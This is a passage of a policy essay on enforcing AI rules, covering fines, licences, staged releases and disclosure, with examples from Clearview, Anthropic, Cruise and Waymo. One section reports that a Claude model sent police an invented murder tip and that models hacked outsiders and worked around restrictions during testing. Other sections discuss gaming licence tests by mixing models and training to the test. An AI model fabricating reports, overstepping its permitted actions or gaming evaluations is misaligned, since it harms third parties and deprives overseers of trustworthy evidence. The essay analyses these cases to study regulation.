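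Prosecutors also have to connect one person to a decision that many people shared. Aleid Wolfsen, the chairman of the Dutch privacy regulator, is quoted in Tech Monitor as saying that directors are liable for a company's privacy violations if they know about them, have the authority to stop them, and fail to do so. Such a rule covers a director who reads a damning safety report and ignores it, but it also gives directors a reason not to ask for the report. A duty to find out, such as a requirement that a named executive sign off on each risk assessment, would partly solve this problem. Wolfsen was speaking about Clearview AI, against which European authorities have tried most of the penalties described so far.

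### Clearview AI

Clearview, a New York company, copies photographs of faces from websites and sells searches of them, mainly to police and other government agencies. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of that person, with links to where they appeared. The company claims to have more than 60 billion photos, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group.

In May 2021, noyb and other campaigners complained about Clearview AI to the authorities of five countries under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and its British counterpart. All five authorities found that Clearview had broken the law, and the Dutch authority later did too. The dates and amounts in the table come from Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* and from *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, a summary by the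 European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators.

| Country | Date of decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.55 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France | May 2023 | €5.2 million more, for disobeying an order to delete data |
| Austria | May 2023 | None |
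| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million |

The EU fines against Clearview total €95.7 million. *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (Solomon, 2025), by the Greek newsroom Solomon and its Italian partner IrpiMedia, found that the company had paid nothing by April 2025. Little had changed by June 2026, when Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* concluded that Europe regulates but does not enforce.

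The fines on Clearview failed because the chance of collecting them was close to zero, not because they were too small. Together they came to nearly half of the company's value in early 2024, which lawyers suing it in the United States estimated at about $225 million. Solomon reports that Clearview appears to have no offices, assets or legal representative in the EU, although the GDPR requires it to appoint a representative. No treaty obliges American courts to enforce European administrative fines.

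Greece's consulate in New York tried to serve the notice on Clearview AI, but nobody from the company came to receive it. Italy had the same trouble, and three years after the fine one of its commissioners was still seeking help from the US Federal Trade Commission, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. He hoped that an American judge might order Clearview to cooperate once it had been properly notified. A Greek official told Solomon that the authority had chosen the maximum fine to name and shame the company and never expected to collect the money.

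Clearview says that it has no premises or customers in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. Most large AI developers could not say the same, because they sell to European customers and would have to give up that income to put themselves out of reach. In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million over automated deactivations of drivers' accounts, as Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*. Uber has its European head office in Amsterdam, so the regulator has a local office to pursue for payment. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download, without selling anything in Europe, would be in a position much closer to Clearview's.

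Clearview contested its fine only in the UK. A tribunal cancelled the fine in October 2023, ruling that the regulator had no jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It held that Clearview's activities relate to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that working for foreign police forces does not take the company outside UK law. It sent the question of whether to uphold the fine back to the lower tribunal, and Clearview then obtained permission to appeal.

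On 19 October 2026, the Court of Appeal began a three-day hearing on Clearview AI's £7.5m UK fine (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). More than four years after the fine, the parties were still arguing over whether the regulator had the power to impose it. Clearview seems to have more to fear from the accompanying order to delete data, which it argues could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

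Clearview's opponents could not reach the company, so they turned to its managers. The Dutch regulator began investigating whether it could fine the directors personally. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its executives, under a section of Austria's Data Protection Act that makes certain privacy violations a crime. Managers could face personal liability and jail, and prosecutors could use EU-wide criminal procedures against them. But a complaint only asks prosecutors to act, and executives who stay in the United States would be hard to arrest. The threat might do little more than keep them from travelling to Europe.

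American courts can reach Clearview, but the company had too little money to pay the damages it could have owed. People in its database brought a class action, partly under an Illinois law that sets damages at $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. At $1,000 each, 225,000 successful claimants would have used up the company's entire estimated value. According to *In re Clearview AI* (Judge Hamilton, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, the mediator attested that Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. The two sides therefore agreed on a payment equivalent to a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at that estimated value.

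An equity stake takes more from the owners than the company could pay in cash, but victims also receive more if the business grows. Two class members objected to profiting from the conduct they had sued over. The appeals court saw no inherent problem with paying in equity, but it threw out the settlement in July 2026 because nobody had separately represented the people due to receive the smallest shares.

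American courts and legislatures have had more success changing what Clearview does. To settle an earlier lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union, the company accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database except as Illinois law allows. Hamilton notes that when other states passed biometric privacy laws, Clearview let their residents opt out or, where it had to, stopped doing business there.

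## Can a rule make developers reveal risks that only they know?

A regulator could use its few inspectors better if it knew which developers had risky models. It could find out by offering all developers the same choice of rules and seeing which they pick. Car insurers do something similar when they sell a cheap policy with a large excess alongside an expensive one with a small excess. Drivers who expect few accidents tend to buy the cheap policy, so the insurer learns something about their risk that it could not have learned by asking.

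Economists call such a choice a screening menu. The Harvard economist Roland Fryer proposed one for AI in March 2026, in *The Economics of Regulating AI*. Fryer thinks current AI laws burden companies while regulators learn little from them. He says some companies he works with have dropped hiring algorithms that chose more on merit than people did, because the legal risk was not worth it.

### A choice of two tracks

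Suppose a regulator offers a liability track and a testing track. On the liability track, a developer need not test its model but pays 200 if the model causes harm. On the testing track, the developer must run tests that cost 10 and pays nothing more.

| Developer | Expected cost on the liability track | Cost on the testing track | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of harm | 2 | 10 | Liability |
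| 10% chance of harm | 20 | 10 | Testing |
| 10% chance of harm, can pay at most 80 | 8 | 10 | Liability |

The first two developers reveal their risk by choosing different tracks. The dividing line is a 5% chance of harm, where the expected charge equals the cost of testing. The riskier developer would also test if it faced a charge of 200 without any menu, provided the tests removed more than half of its risk. But with the menu, the regulator learns which developers are risky before anything goes wrong and can check that they run the tests.

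The third row shows how the menu fails when firms cannot pay the whole charge. The dividing line moves up to 12.5%, so both types choose liability and the regulator cannot tell them apart. A subsidy that cut the developer's testing cost to 5 would separate them again, because the risky developer expects to pay 8 on the liability track and the safe one only 0.8. The regulator could instead reserve the liability track for developers that deposit more than 100 in advance. But a safe start-up with only 80 would then have to spend 10 on tests it does not need.

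Fryer's own menu instead steers safe firms towards transparency and risky firms towards strict liability, according to a summary of his article, *WSJ Opinion* (2026). One track offers lighter rules in return for full transparency to a certified auditor, which would burden a safe firm little but ruin a firm with something to hide. The other imposes strict liability, with penalties that match the harm to society, but requires no transparency, so nobody inspects the risky firms that choose it. Risky firms that cannot pay in full like this track even more, because they pay for only part of the harm. When the harm would exceed a developer's assets, it seems better to steer risky developers towards testing.

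The United Nations University's *Cutting the Cake of AI Governance* suggests a different way to get honest answers, based on the rule that one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. The developer discloses its model's risks and proposes tests for it, and the regulator picks the strictest. But the regulator may not know every risk, whereas someone choosing a piece of cake can see the whole cake. A developer that knows which test its model would fail can therefore leave that test off the list.

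*Screening for Choice Sets* (2026) studies cases where someone hides which technologies they have. The paper finds that preventing this takes extreme incentives in situations that never arise if the rules work. A regulator with capped fines may be unable to threaten such severe penalties.

### When a developer underrates its own risk

A menu can reveal only what developers believe about their risks. If a developer has a 10% chance of causing harm but sincerely thinks the chance is 2%, it chooses the liability track over testing because it expects to pay 4, although its true expected cost is 20.

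*WSJ Opinion* notes that start-ups may not yet understand their own systems. Large developers can also be wrong about theirs. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the disclosure, says that the company then revised its past assessment of risks from known chemical and biological weapons. Until Anthropic found the gap, even an honest answer from the company would have been too optimistic.

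Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a developer's optimism is sincere or merely convenient. Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which its models hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of a test, rather than evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked back this explanation, according to a critic's list reproduced by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A regulator would not need to judge the developer's sincerity if the rule worked either way.

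### Why taxes on harm fail

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, look for such a rule. In their model, developers are more optimistic than the regulator, which cannot tell how optimistic any of them is. A developer first releases its AI to some or all of $N$ people. After seeing what happened, it can release the AI to everyone or withdraw it. Each user benefits from the AI but may also harm everyone else.

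In a simplified example, an AI is worth 10 to each user, and the developer charges 10 for it. The AI is either harmless or causes 40 of harm to other people per user. The regulator considers both equally likely, so it expects harm of 20 per user. The developer thinks there is only a 10% chance that the AI is harmful, so it expects harm of 4 per user.

The regulator estimates that releasing the AI to everyone at once would lose society 10 per user. A small trial would be better because it has a 50% chance of showing that the AI is harmless, and a full release would then gain 10 per person. The average later gain is therefore 5 per person, while the early loss comes only from the people in the trial.

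The regulator could tax the developer for harm after it happens. A tax equal to the harm done to others, called a Pigouvian tax, would work here if both sides held the same beliefs. But this developer earns 10 per user and expects to pay only 4 in tax, so it releases the AI to everyone.

The regulator could instead charge the expected harm of 20 per user in advance. Full release would then cost the developer 10 per user, so it would run a trial first, but the trial would be too large. The developer is 90% sure that the trial will go well, so it expects a later profit of 9 per person, while the regulator expects a gain of 5. The developer is therefore willing to pay for more testers.

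To calculate the right size, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a trial with $m$ users reveals the risk with probability $(m/\kappa)^\alpha$. Here $\kappa$ is the number of users that makes the answer certain, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, so each extra user adds less information than the last. The best trial size is

$$m = \kappa\left(\frac{\alpha\Lambda N}{\kappa}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

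or $\kappa$ if the formula gives a larger number. $\Lambda$ is the expected later gain per person divided by the expected loss per tester. Suppose that certainty takes half the population, $\alpha$ is 1/2, and the two periods count equally. For the regulator, $\Lambda$ is 5/10 and the best trial covers 12.5% of the population. For the developer, $\Lambda$ is 9/10 and the best trial covers about 40%.

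An additional tax could shrink the trial to the right size, but the right amount depends on how optimistic the developer is. A developer that claimed to share the regulator's worries would owe no additional tax, so every developer would say it did. If the regulator set the same tax for everyone, the most optimistic developers would still test on too many people and the least optimistic on too few.

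### A limited release, then a decision

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule with two stages. The regulator first decides whether the AI is safe enough for immediate release. If not, it allows a trial limited to the size it considers best (12.5% of the population in their example). After the trial, it either permits full release or orders the developer to withdraw the AI.

The limit works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes. Every developer in the model wants a trial at least as large as the one the regulator wants, so they all go up to the limit. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this achieves the best possible outcome, judged by the regulator's beliefs. The limit also works when developers cannot pay for all the harm they might do. A tax on actual harm fails in that case, even if everyone agrees about the risk.

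The trial produces information that neither side had before, and Guerreiro and colleagues stress that it is not a way to extract a secret. It therefore handles sincere mistakes better than a screening menu does, but it relies heavily on the regulator's judgment. If the developer's 10% figure was right, the trial delayed a product that would have gained society 6 per user.

The result also depends on harm growing in proportion to the number of users, so that a limited release reveals how bad a full release would be. Some harms may not grow this way. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of AI-driven social media that polarises the public and distorts elections, which might become visible only once much of the electorate uses it. They also assume that early harm predicts later harm, apart from random error, but a trial lasting a few months would underestimate any harm that takes years to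 develop.

Trials may also miss deliberate misuse. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real case of a developer limiting a release to learn about risks. But if the developer chooses trustworthy users, it learns little about what criminals would do with the model.

The model also assumes that everyone can see the trial's results and that the developer can withdraw the AI afterwards. If the developer runs the trial and writes the report, it can leave out bad results, and the regulator must again rely on the developer's honesty. Nobody can recall an AI that people have already downloaded. A developer could run the trial on its own servers before releasing the AI for download, but that would not test how the AI behaves if users later remove its safeguards.

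### Discounts for owning up

When a developer does know about a violation, the regulator can offer it a smaller fine for reporting itself. In the earlier audit example, a developer that skips safeguards costing 10 expects to pay 15 in fines, so it will confess if the fine for doing so is below 15. The reduced fine must also be above 10, because otherwise a developer could save money by skipping the safeguards and then confessing. In general, the reduced fine $r$ must satisfy

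$$c < r < pF.$$

If the regulator audits only one developer in ten, the expected penalty is 6 and no reduced fine can meet both conditions, so a discount cannot make up for a low chance of detection. With enough audits, most developers would install the safeguards anyway, and confessions would come mainly from developers that broke the rules by accident or had unusually high costs.

American environmental law has a discount of this kind. The Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company discovers a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and fixes it. The company must still give up any money it saved by breaking the rules.

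The EU's AI Act sets no fixed discount for companies that report their own violations. It directs national authorities to consider self-reporting when they set fines, but its separate list of factors for fining developers of general-purpose models does not mention it. If the European Commission fines OpenAI and Anthropic in full over the incidents they disclosed, other developers will have a reason not to disclose theirs.

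American states have relied on reporting duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a deadline of 72 hours. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Even if detection were certain, that penalty would not deter a developer from hiding an incident if it expected the bad publicity from reporting it to cost more than $1 million.

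### Employees as a source of information

Employees may know about risks that their company has not reported. Suppose the regulator can audit only one developer in ten, and there is an independent one-in-ten chance that an employee reports a lie. A lying developer's chance of getting caught rises from 10% to 19%, and with a fine of 60, the expected penalty rises from 6 to 11.4. That is more than the safeguards' cost of 10, so they become worth paying for without any more audits.

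An employee who reports a risk may lose a job, unvested shares and future work in a small industry. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower law has protected people who report violations of the AI Act. Neither law offers a reward for reporting.

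The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases where penalties exceed $1 million. An AI company's employee could qualify by showing that the company misled investors about safety, but showing only that a model is dangerous would not be enough. The same percentages would do little under SB 53, since 30% of its maximum penalty is $300,000, probably much less than a senior AI researcher would put at risk. For a firm with $50 billion in revenue, 10% of the EU's maximum fine would be $150 million. A reward that large would overcome most people's fear of losing their job, though it could also tempt an employee to let a violation grow before reporting it.

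### What Anthropic's public reports left out

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, and outside reviewers have compared some of them with non-public material. Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the internal version of the August 2026 report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. But examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

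The public therefore got a similar conclusion about overall risk but a more favorable account of one of the safeguards. The reviewers worked only from the internal report, so they could find what Anthropic had left out of the public version but not what it had left out of both. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

METR had much more access when it examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public report, Anthropic said that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed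 the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public version would have had less reason to suspect this.

In theory, withholding evidence should hurt a developer. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 that if readers assume the worst about any firm that stays silent, the safest firm will disclose its evidence to set itself apart. The next safest then has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the riskiest firm is silent. The argument fails if firms may have an innocent reason for silence, because readers can no longer assume the worst.

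Trade secrets are one such reason. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable in a race, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the evidence. METR had kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. A law could give every outside reviewer that right, so that readers would at least know how much they were taking on trust.

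### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness account of a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to make up and perform tasks on random web pages. The company had told it not to submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

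On 28 September, Anthropic found in its test logs a false homicide tip that Claude had sent to Philadelphia police, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which models exploited software flaws or worked around restrictions on data. The company said the cases had minimal real-world impact. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

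Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of the 83 days before it was published. A false tip is probably too minor to fall under California's reporting law, but even if that law had applied, the company would have met its 15-day deadline with four days to spare. New York's 72-hour deadline would have saved about eight days, but neither deadline would have made Anthropic look at its logs sooner.

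Like the tip, the earliest of the hacking incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July took months to come to light, as it dated from April. The company searched 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A developer that searched less thoroughly would have had less to report and would have attracted less criticism.

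After the October disclosure, White House officials said AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*). Victims who hear about an incident can complain, as the Philadelphia police did, but a developer must find the incident before it can notify anyone.

A regulator could require developers to search their logs at fixed intervals, or start the reporting deadline on the day of the incident. Anthropic would have been 68 days late under a 15-day deadline that started then. Such a deadline would give developers a reason to monitor their models closely, but a developer that found an old incident would already be late and might be tempted to hide it. A reduced fine for late reports would weaken that temptation, but it would still have to cost more than proper monitoring to give developers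 a reason to monitor.

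## Can a licence keep unsafe systems out without keeping safe ones out?

A government can forbid developers to sell an AI system until they have shown that it is safe, as medicines regulators do with new drugs. But tests are imperfect, so the regulator will sometimes approve unsafe systems and reject safe ones. An application fee can reduce both errors, because developers usually know better than the regulator whether their systems are likely to pass.

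Suppose that the fee is $15 million and a licence is worth $100 million. If unsafe systems pass the test one time in five, an application for one brings in $20 million on average, so its developer will try its luck. If they pass one time in ten, the average is $10 million and the developer stays away. A developer with a safe system will apply if its chance of passing is above 15%. In general, with a fee of $C$ and a licence worth $R$, the authority needs

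$$\text{unsafe systems' chance of passing} \;\le\; \frac{C}{R} \;<\; \text{safe systems' chance of passing}.$$

The test can therefore be quite poor, provided that safe systems pass it more often than unsafe ones and the fee is set correctly. Singh and colleagues show that the test can also be too strict, because nobody applies if even compliant systems pass less than 15% of the time.

A licence for a leading AI model could be worth much more than $100 million. If the licence is worth $10 billion, a $15 million fee deters unsafe developers only when their systems pass less than 0.15% of the time. A fee of $1.5 billion would raise the limit back to 15%, but few start-ups could pay it.

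### Two failing models that pass together

A licence can do more than admit or exclude a provider. In Singh and colleagues' model, it caps the price the provider may charge, and the cap depends on how the system does in tests. The aim is that only compliant providers can expect to earn more than the licence fee, but some requirements make this impossible.

Suppose a system must be more than 70% accurate for each of two groups of people. A developer has two models that both fail, but it can toss a coin for each query to decide which model answers.

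| System | Accuracy for group 1 | Accuracy for group 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | Fails |
| Model B | 60% | 90% | Fails |
| Coin toss between A and B | 75% | 75% | Passes |

Another developer has a single model that is 75% accurate for both groups. The model complies with the rule, so if the fee is 10, its developer should expect to earn more than that, say 12. Its test answers look just like those from the coin toss, so the expected income from the coin toss must also be 12. The coin toss uses each model half the time, so this income is the average of what A and B would be expected to earn alone. At least one of them must therefore have an expected income of 12 or more, which makes it worth licensing even though it breaks the rule. If the regulator lowers the payments until neither A nor B can recover the fee, the compliant model can't recover it either.

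Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can exclude every non-compliant provider while keeping every compliant one if and only if the set of failing test patterns is closed and convex. Convex means that any random mix of failing systems also fails. Closed means, roughly, that a system exactly on the limit fails, as it does when the rule requires accuracy above 70% but not when it requires at least 70%. Expected payments change smoothly with accuracy, so a licence that rewarded a system at exactly 70% would also reward one just below it.

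These conditions are also sufficient. If the failing patterns form a closed, convex set, the regulator can draw a straight line (or a flat surface, with more than two measurements) between them and any compliant pattern. It can then offer a licence that pays more for results on the compliant side.

A single requirement for average accuracy does not have this flaw, since two models that each score below 70% overall still score below 70% when mixed. Checklists usually do have it, because a system fails if it misses any one item, and a mix of systems that miss different items may pass them all.

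The impossibility depends on the coin toss earning the average of what A and B would earn. This holds if the regulator pays for each test answer separately, but may not hold if it judges a long test as a whole. If it asks 1,000 questions for each group and grants a licence only when both scores exceed 70%, A and B will almost never pass and the honest 75% model almost always will. Longer tests therefore solve much of the problem, although a model that is exactly 70% accurate for one group would still pass about half the time.

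The coin toss would pass the long test too. Singh and colleagues regard this as evasion because the developer has improved neither model, but a service that really tosses a coin for every query gives both groups 75% accuracy. Mixing the models only during the test and then selling model A to everyone would be worse. Some AI services already route queries among several models, so a regulator would have to check that the system on sale works the same way as the one it tested.

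### The cost of closing the loophole

Singh and colleagues fix this by banning every mix of failing systems as well as the systems themselves. Some compliant providers would then lose money on a licence, so they stay out.

In the two-group example, this loss is large. A model that scores 100% for one group and exactly 70% for the other fails, and so does a model with those scores reversed. A system that chooses between them by coin toss scores 85% for both groups. To exclude all such mixes, the regulator must reject every system whose two scores average 85% or less, including the honest model with 75%. On a plot of all the score pairs that met the original rule, the repaired rule excludes half the area.

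Longer checklists make this worse. With $k$ groups, the average score must exceed

$$100-\frac{30}{k}$$

per cent. For ten groups that is 97%, although the original rule asked for only 70% in each. The repair costs less if the regulator knows that no model can do so well. If no model can exceed 90% for either of two groups, an average above 80% is enough.

The regulator could instead replace the checklist with a rule that the two scores must average more than 75%. Mixing does not get around this rule, but a model that scores 95% and 60% would pass it. So the regulator has to choose between letting in some systems that serve one group badly and keeping out some that serve everyone acceptably.

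Singh and colleagues tested their licences in three experiments. In one, a simulation, a provider mixed three banned patterns of results in equal parts. A regulator that checked for each pattern separately gave the provider a profitable licence, while a regulator that also banned mixtures did not.

Another experiment trained classifiers on bird photos in which 95% of waterbirds appeared in front of water. An ordinary classifier trained on these photos learns to judge birds partly by the background. The researchers treated this classifier as non-compliant and compared it with one trained to avoid the shortcut. With a fee of 15 and a maximum licence value of 250, the compliant classifier reached the maximum and the other never recovered its fee. Most of the difference came from hard cases, such as waterbirds on land. However, the regulator had used an ordinary classifier to define non-compliance,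 so it knew in advance what to look for. It would have less success with a fault nobody had anticipated.

The last experiment simulated a fairness rule that required the rates of favourable decisions for two groups to differ by less than 60 percentage points. The licence used a cautious measure that tends to overstate the gap. Providers with a gap of 50 points complied with the rule but could still find it unprofitable to enter. Providers began to participate once their gap fell to about 45 points. None of the experiments involved real companies deciding whether to apply.

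### Bidding with safety

A pass mark gives developers no reason to do better than the minimum. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes making developers compete on safety through an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid whether or not it wins. A developer's bid is the money it spends on making its model safer, which it cannot get back.

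The regulator announces a pass mark, a deadline and a reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval. It scores every model submitted by the deadline and rejects those below the pass mark. It then pairs the remaining models at random and rewards the developer of the safer model in each pair. The other developer may still sell its model.

Under a pass mark alone, Bornstein and colleagues prove, developers spend exactly what it costs to pass, or don't apply if a licence is worth less than that. With the reward, a developer that values it at $v$ spends

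$$b = p + vF(v)-\int_0^v F(z)\,dz,$$

where $p$ is the cost of passing and $F(v)$ is the share of competitors that value the reward at less than $v$. This is an equilibrium, and everyone who values the reward spends more than $p$.

For example, suppose that passing costs $10 million and that developers value the reward at amounts spread evenly between zero and $4 million. A developer at the top of the range spends $12 million and is almost certain to win. One that values the reward at $2 million spends $10.5 million and wins half the time. Developers spend about $10.7 million on average, so this reward improves safety only modestly.

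In Bornstein and colleagues' calculations, the auction raised spending on compliance by about 20% and participation by about 15% compared with a pass mark. The gain in participation almost disappeared when passing was very cheap or very expensive. These figures come from assumed distributions of what licences and rewards are worth, not from data on real companies. Developers received no reward under the pass mark, so part of the gain is the effect of a subsidy. In a race, faster approval might be a stronger reward than money, because it would let the safer developer reach the market first.

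The auction also assumes that the regulator can measure safety with a single score and that a higher score always costs more to achieve. To support the second assumption, Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers to identify gender and varied the racial mix of the training photos. As the share of photos from the minority group rose from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal error rates fell from 22.6 to 9.4. Gathering more varied photos costs money, so safety and cost rose together in this experiment.

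A single score is harder to justify for a model that can write software, give medical advice and help with chemistry. Bornstein and colleagues suggest weighting several measures and adding them up. This avoids the mixing problem, but a developer could then offset a dangerous weakness in one area with easy improvements in another. The reward would also give developers more reason to train models for the test, a practice that already makes AI evaluations unreliable.

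### When to wait

A regulator can set a pass mark only for harms it knows to test for. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model a technology that many sectors of the economy can adopt and whose dangers become clear only over time, as it is used. If a sector may be unable to stop using the technology after something goes wrong, waiting to adopt it is valuable because society can still choose differently once it knows more.

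Suppose two sectors could now adopt an AI that has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Neither could undo any damage later, but a year of use elsewhere would show whether the AI is dangerous. Firms bear a quarter of any harm.

| | Customer service | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from adopting a year earlier | 10 | 20 |
| Harm if the AI is dangerous | 30 | 200 |
| Expected harm | 6 | 40 |
| Expected net gain to society | 4 | −20 |
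| Expected net gain to firms | 8.5 | 10 |

Society should use the AI in customer service now but wait to use it in the power grid, while firms in both sectors want to use it immediately. A tax on all AI use would have to exceed 10 to stop the power companies, and a tax that high would also stop the customer service firms. A one-year ban covering only the power grid would delay the power companies and let the customer service firms go ahead. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise find that regulating all sectors alike helps but is generally not enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they think a tax combined with restrictions on particular sectors could work best.

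In their model, adoption should start slowly and usually speed up later, but faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption. If the harm is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a rapidly improving AI soon puts more at stake, so it is better to learn more before relying on it.

The argument weakens if little can be learned by waiting. If no one in a sector is allowed to use AI, there will be no evidence of how it performs there, and experience with customer service chatbots may reveal little about AI in power grids. A commentary in Project Syndicate starts from the same worry about irreversible harm and concludes that society should run more small experiments and look for ways to make adoption easier to reverse. One way to do so would be a limited release followed by a second decision, as Guerreiro and colleagues propose.

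### How Cruise lost its permit

California has licensed driverless cars in stages for years. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and finally applies to offer the cars to the public. According to a California State Assembly analysis, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver, and six have received permits to test without one. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues these permits and can suspend them.

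On 2 October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran the pedestrian over. After stopping, it tried to pull over and moved about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles per hour, with the pedestrian underneath.

The DMV met Cruise the next day. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video the DMV saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise disputed this account. In *Cruise shuts down self driving cars due to California safety concerns*, a spokesperson said the company had shared the material proactively and swiftly.

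On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service. Its main stated reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could request a hearing, but this would not delay the suspension. It had to show that it had corrected the problems before it could resume, though it could still test with safety drivers. By contrast, four years after Britain's privacy regulator fined Clearview, they were still in court and Clearview had paid nothing.

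Cruise responded by halting its robotaxis throughout the United States. It later agreed to pay state and federal authorities about $2.1 million in fines and settlements, which was tiny compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on the company. General Motors abandoned the robotaxis in December 2024, citing costs and competition.

Suspending a permit avoids some weaknesses of fines. The firm loses its income from the licensed activity, so the penalty is larger for firms with more to gain from the market. A regulator can also suspend the permit of a firm that has no cash to pay a fine. But the threat depends on future income, so it has less effect on a firm that expects to fail anyway.

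The case also shows that a licensing authority can depend on the company it supervises for information, even after a serious injury on a public street. If the other agency had not told the DMV what happened, Cruise might have kept its permits for longer.

### Waymo and the freeways

The DMV's dispute with Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, was about performance rather than disclosure. In May 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo paused its freeway rides and filed a recall in June that described more than a dozen such incidents. It was back on freeways by late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

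On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. The agency called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because earlier restrictions and fixes had not stopped them from entering construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

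The DMV acted before anyone was hurt. Waymo said the construction-zone incident caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). If that advantage holds on freeways, the ban could cause some injuries by moving passengers back into human-driven cars.

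This is again a choice between judging a system by its average performance and judging it by a checklist. Waymo does well on average but failed a specific requirement that matters a great deal to road workers. The DMV limited the disruption of enforcing that requirement by restricting Waymo only on freeways, where its cars had failed. Waymo could continue driverless rides on city streets and test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. To resume driverless freeway rides, it must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

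Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. The company said it wanted to evaluate its performance, and it may also have wanted to avoid a similar incident elsewhere while California was deciding. A licence in one important market can evidently affect what a company does in others.

### From cars to general-purpose models

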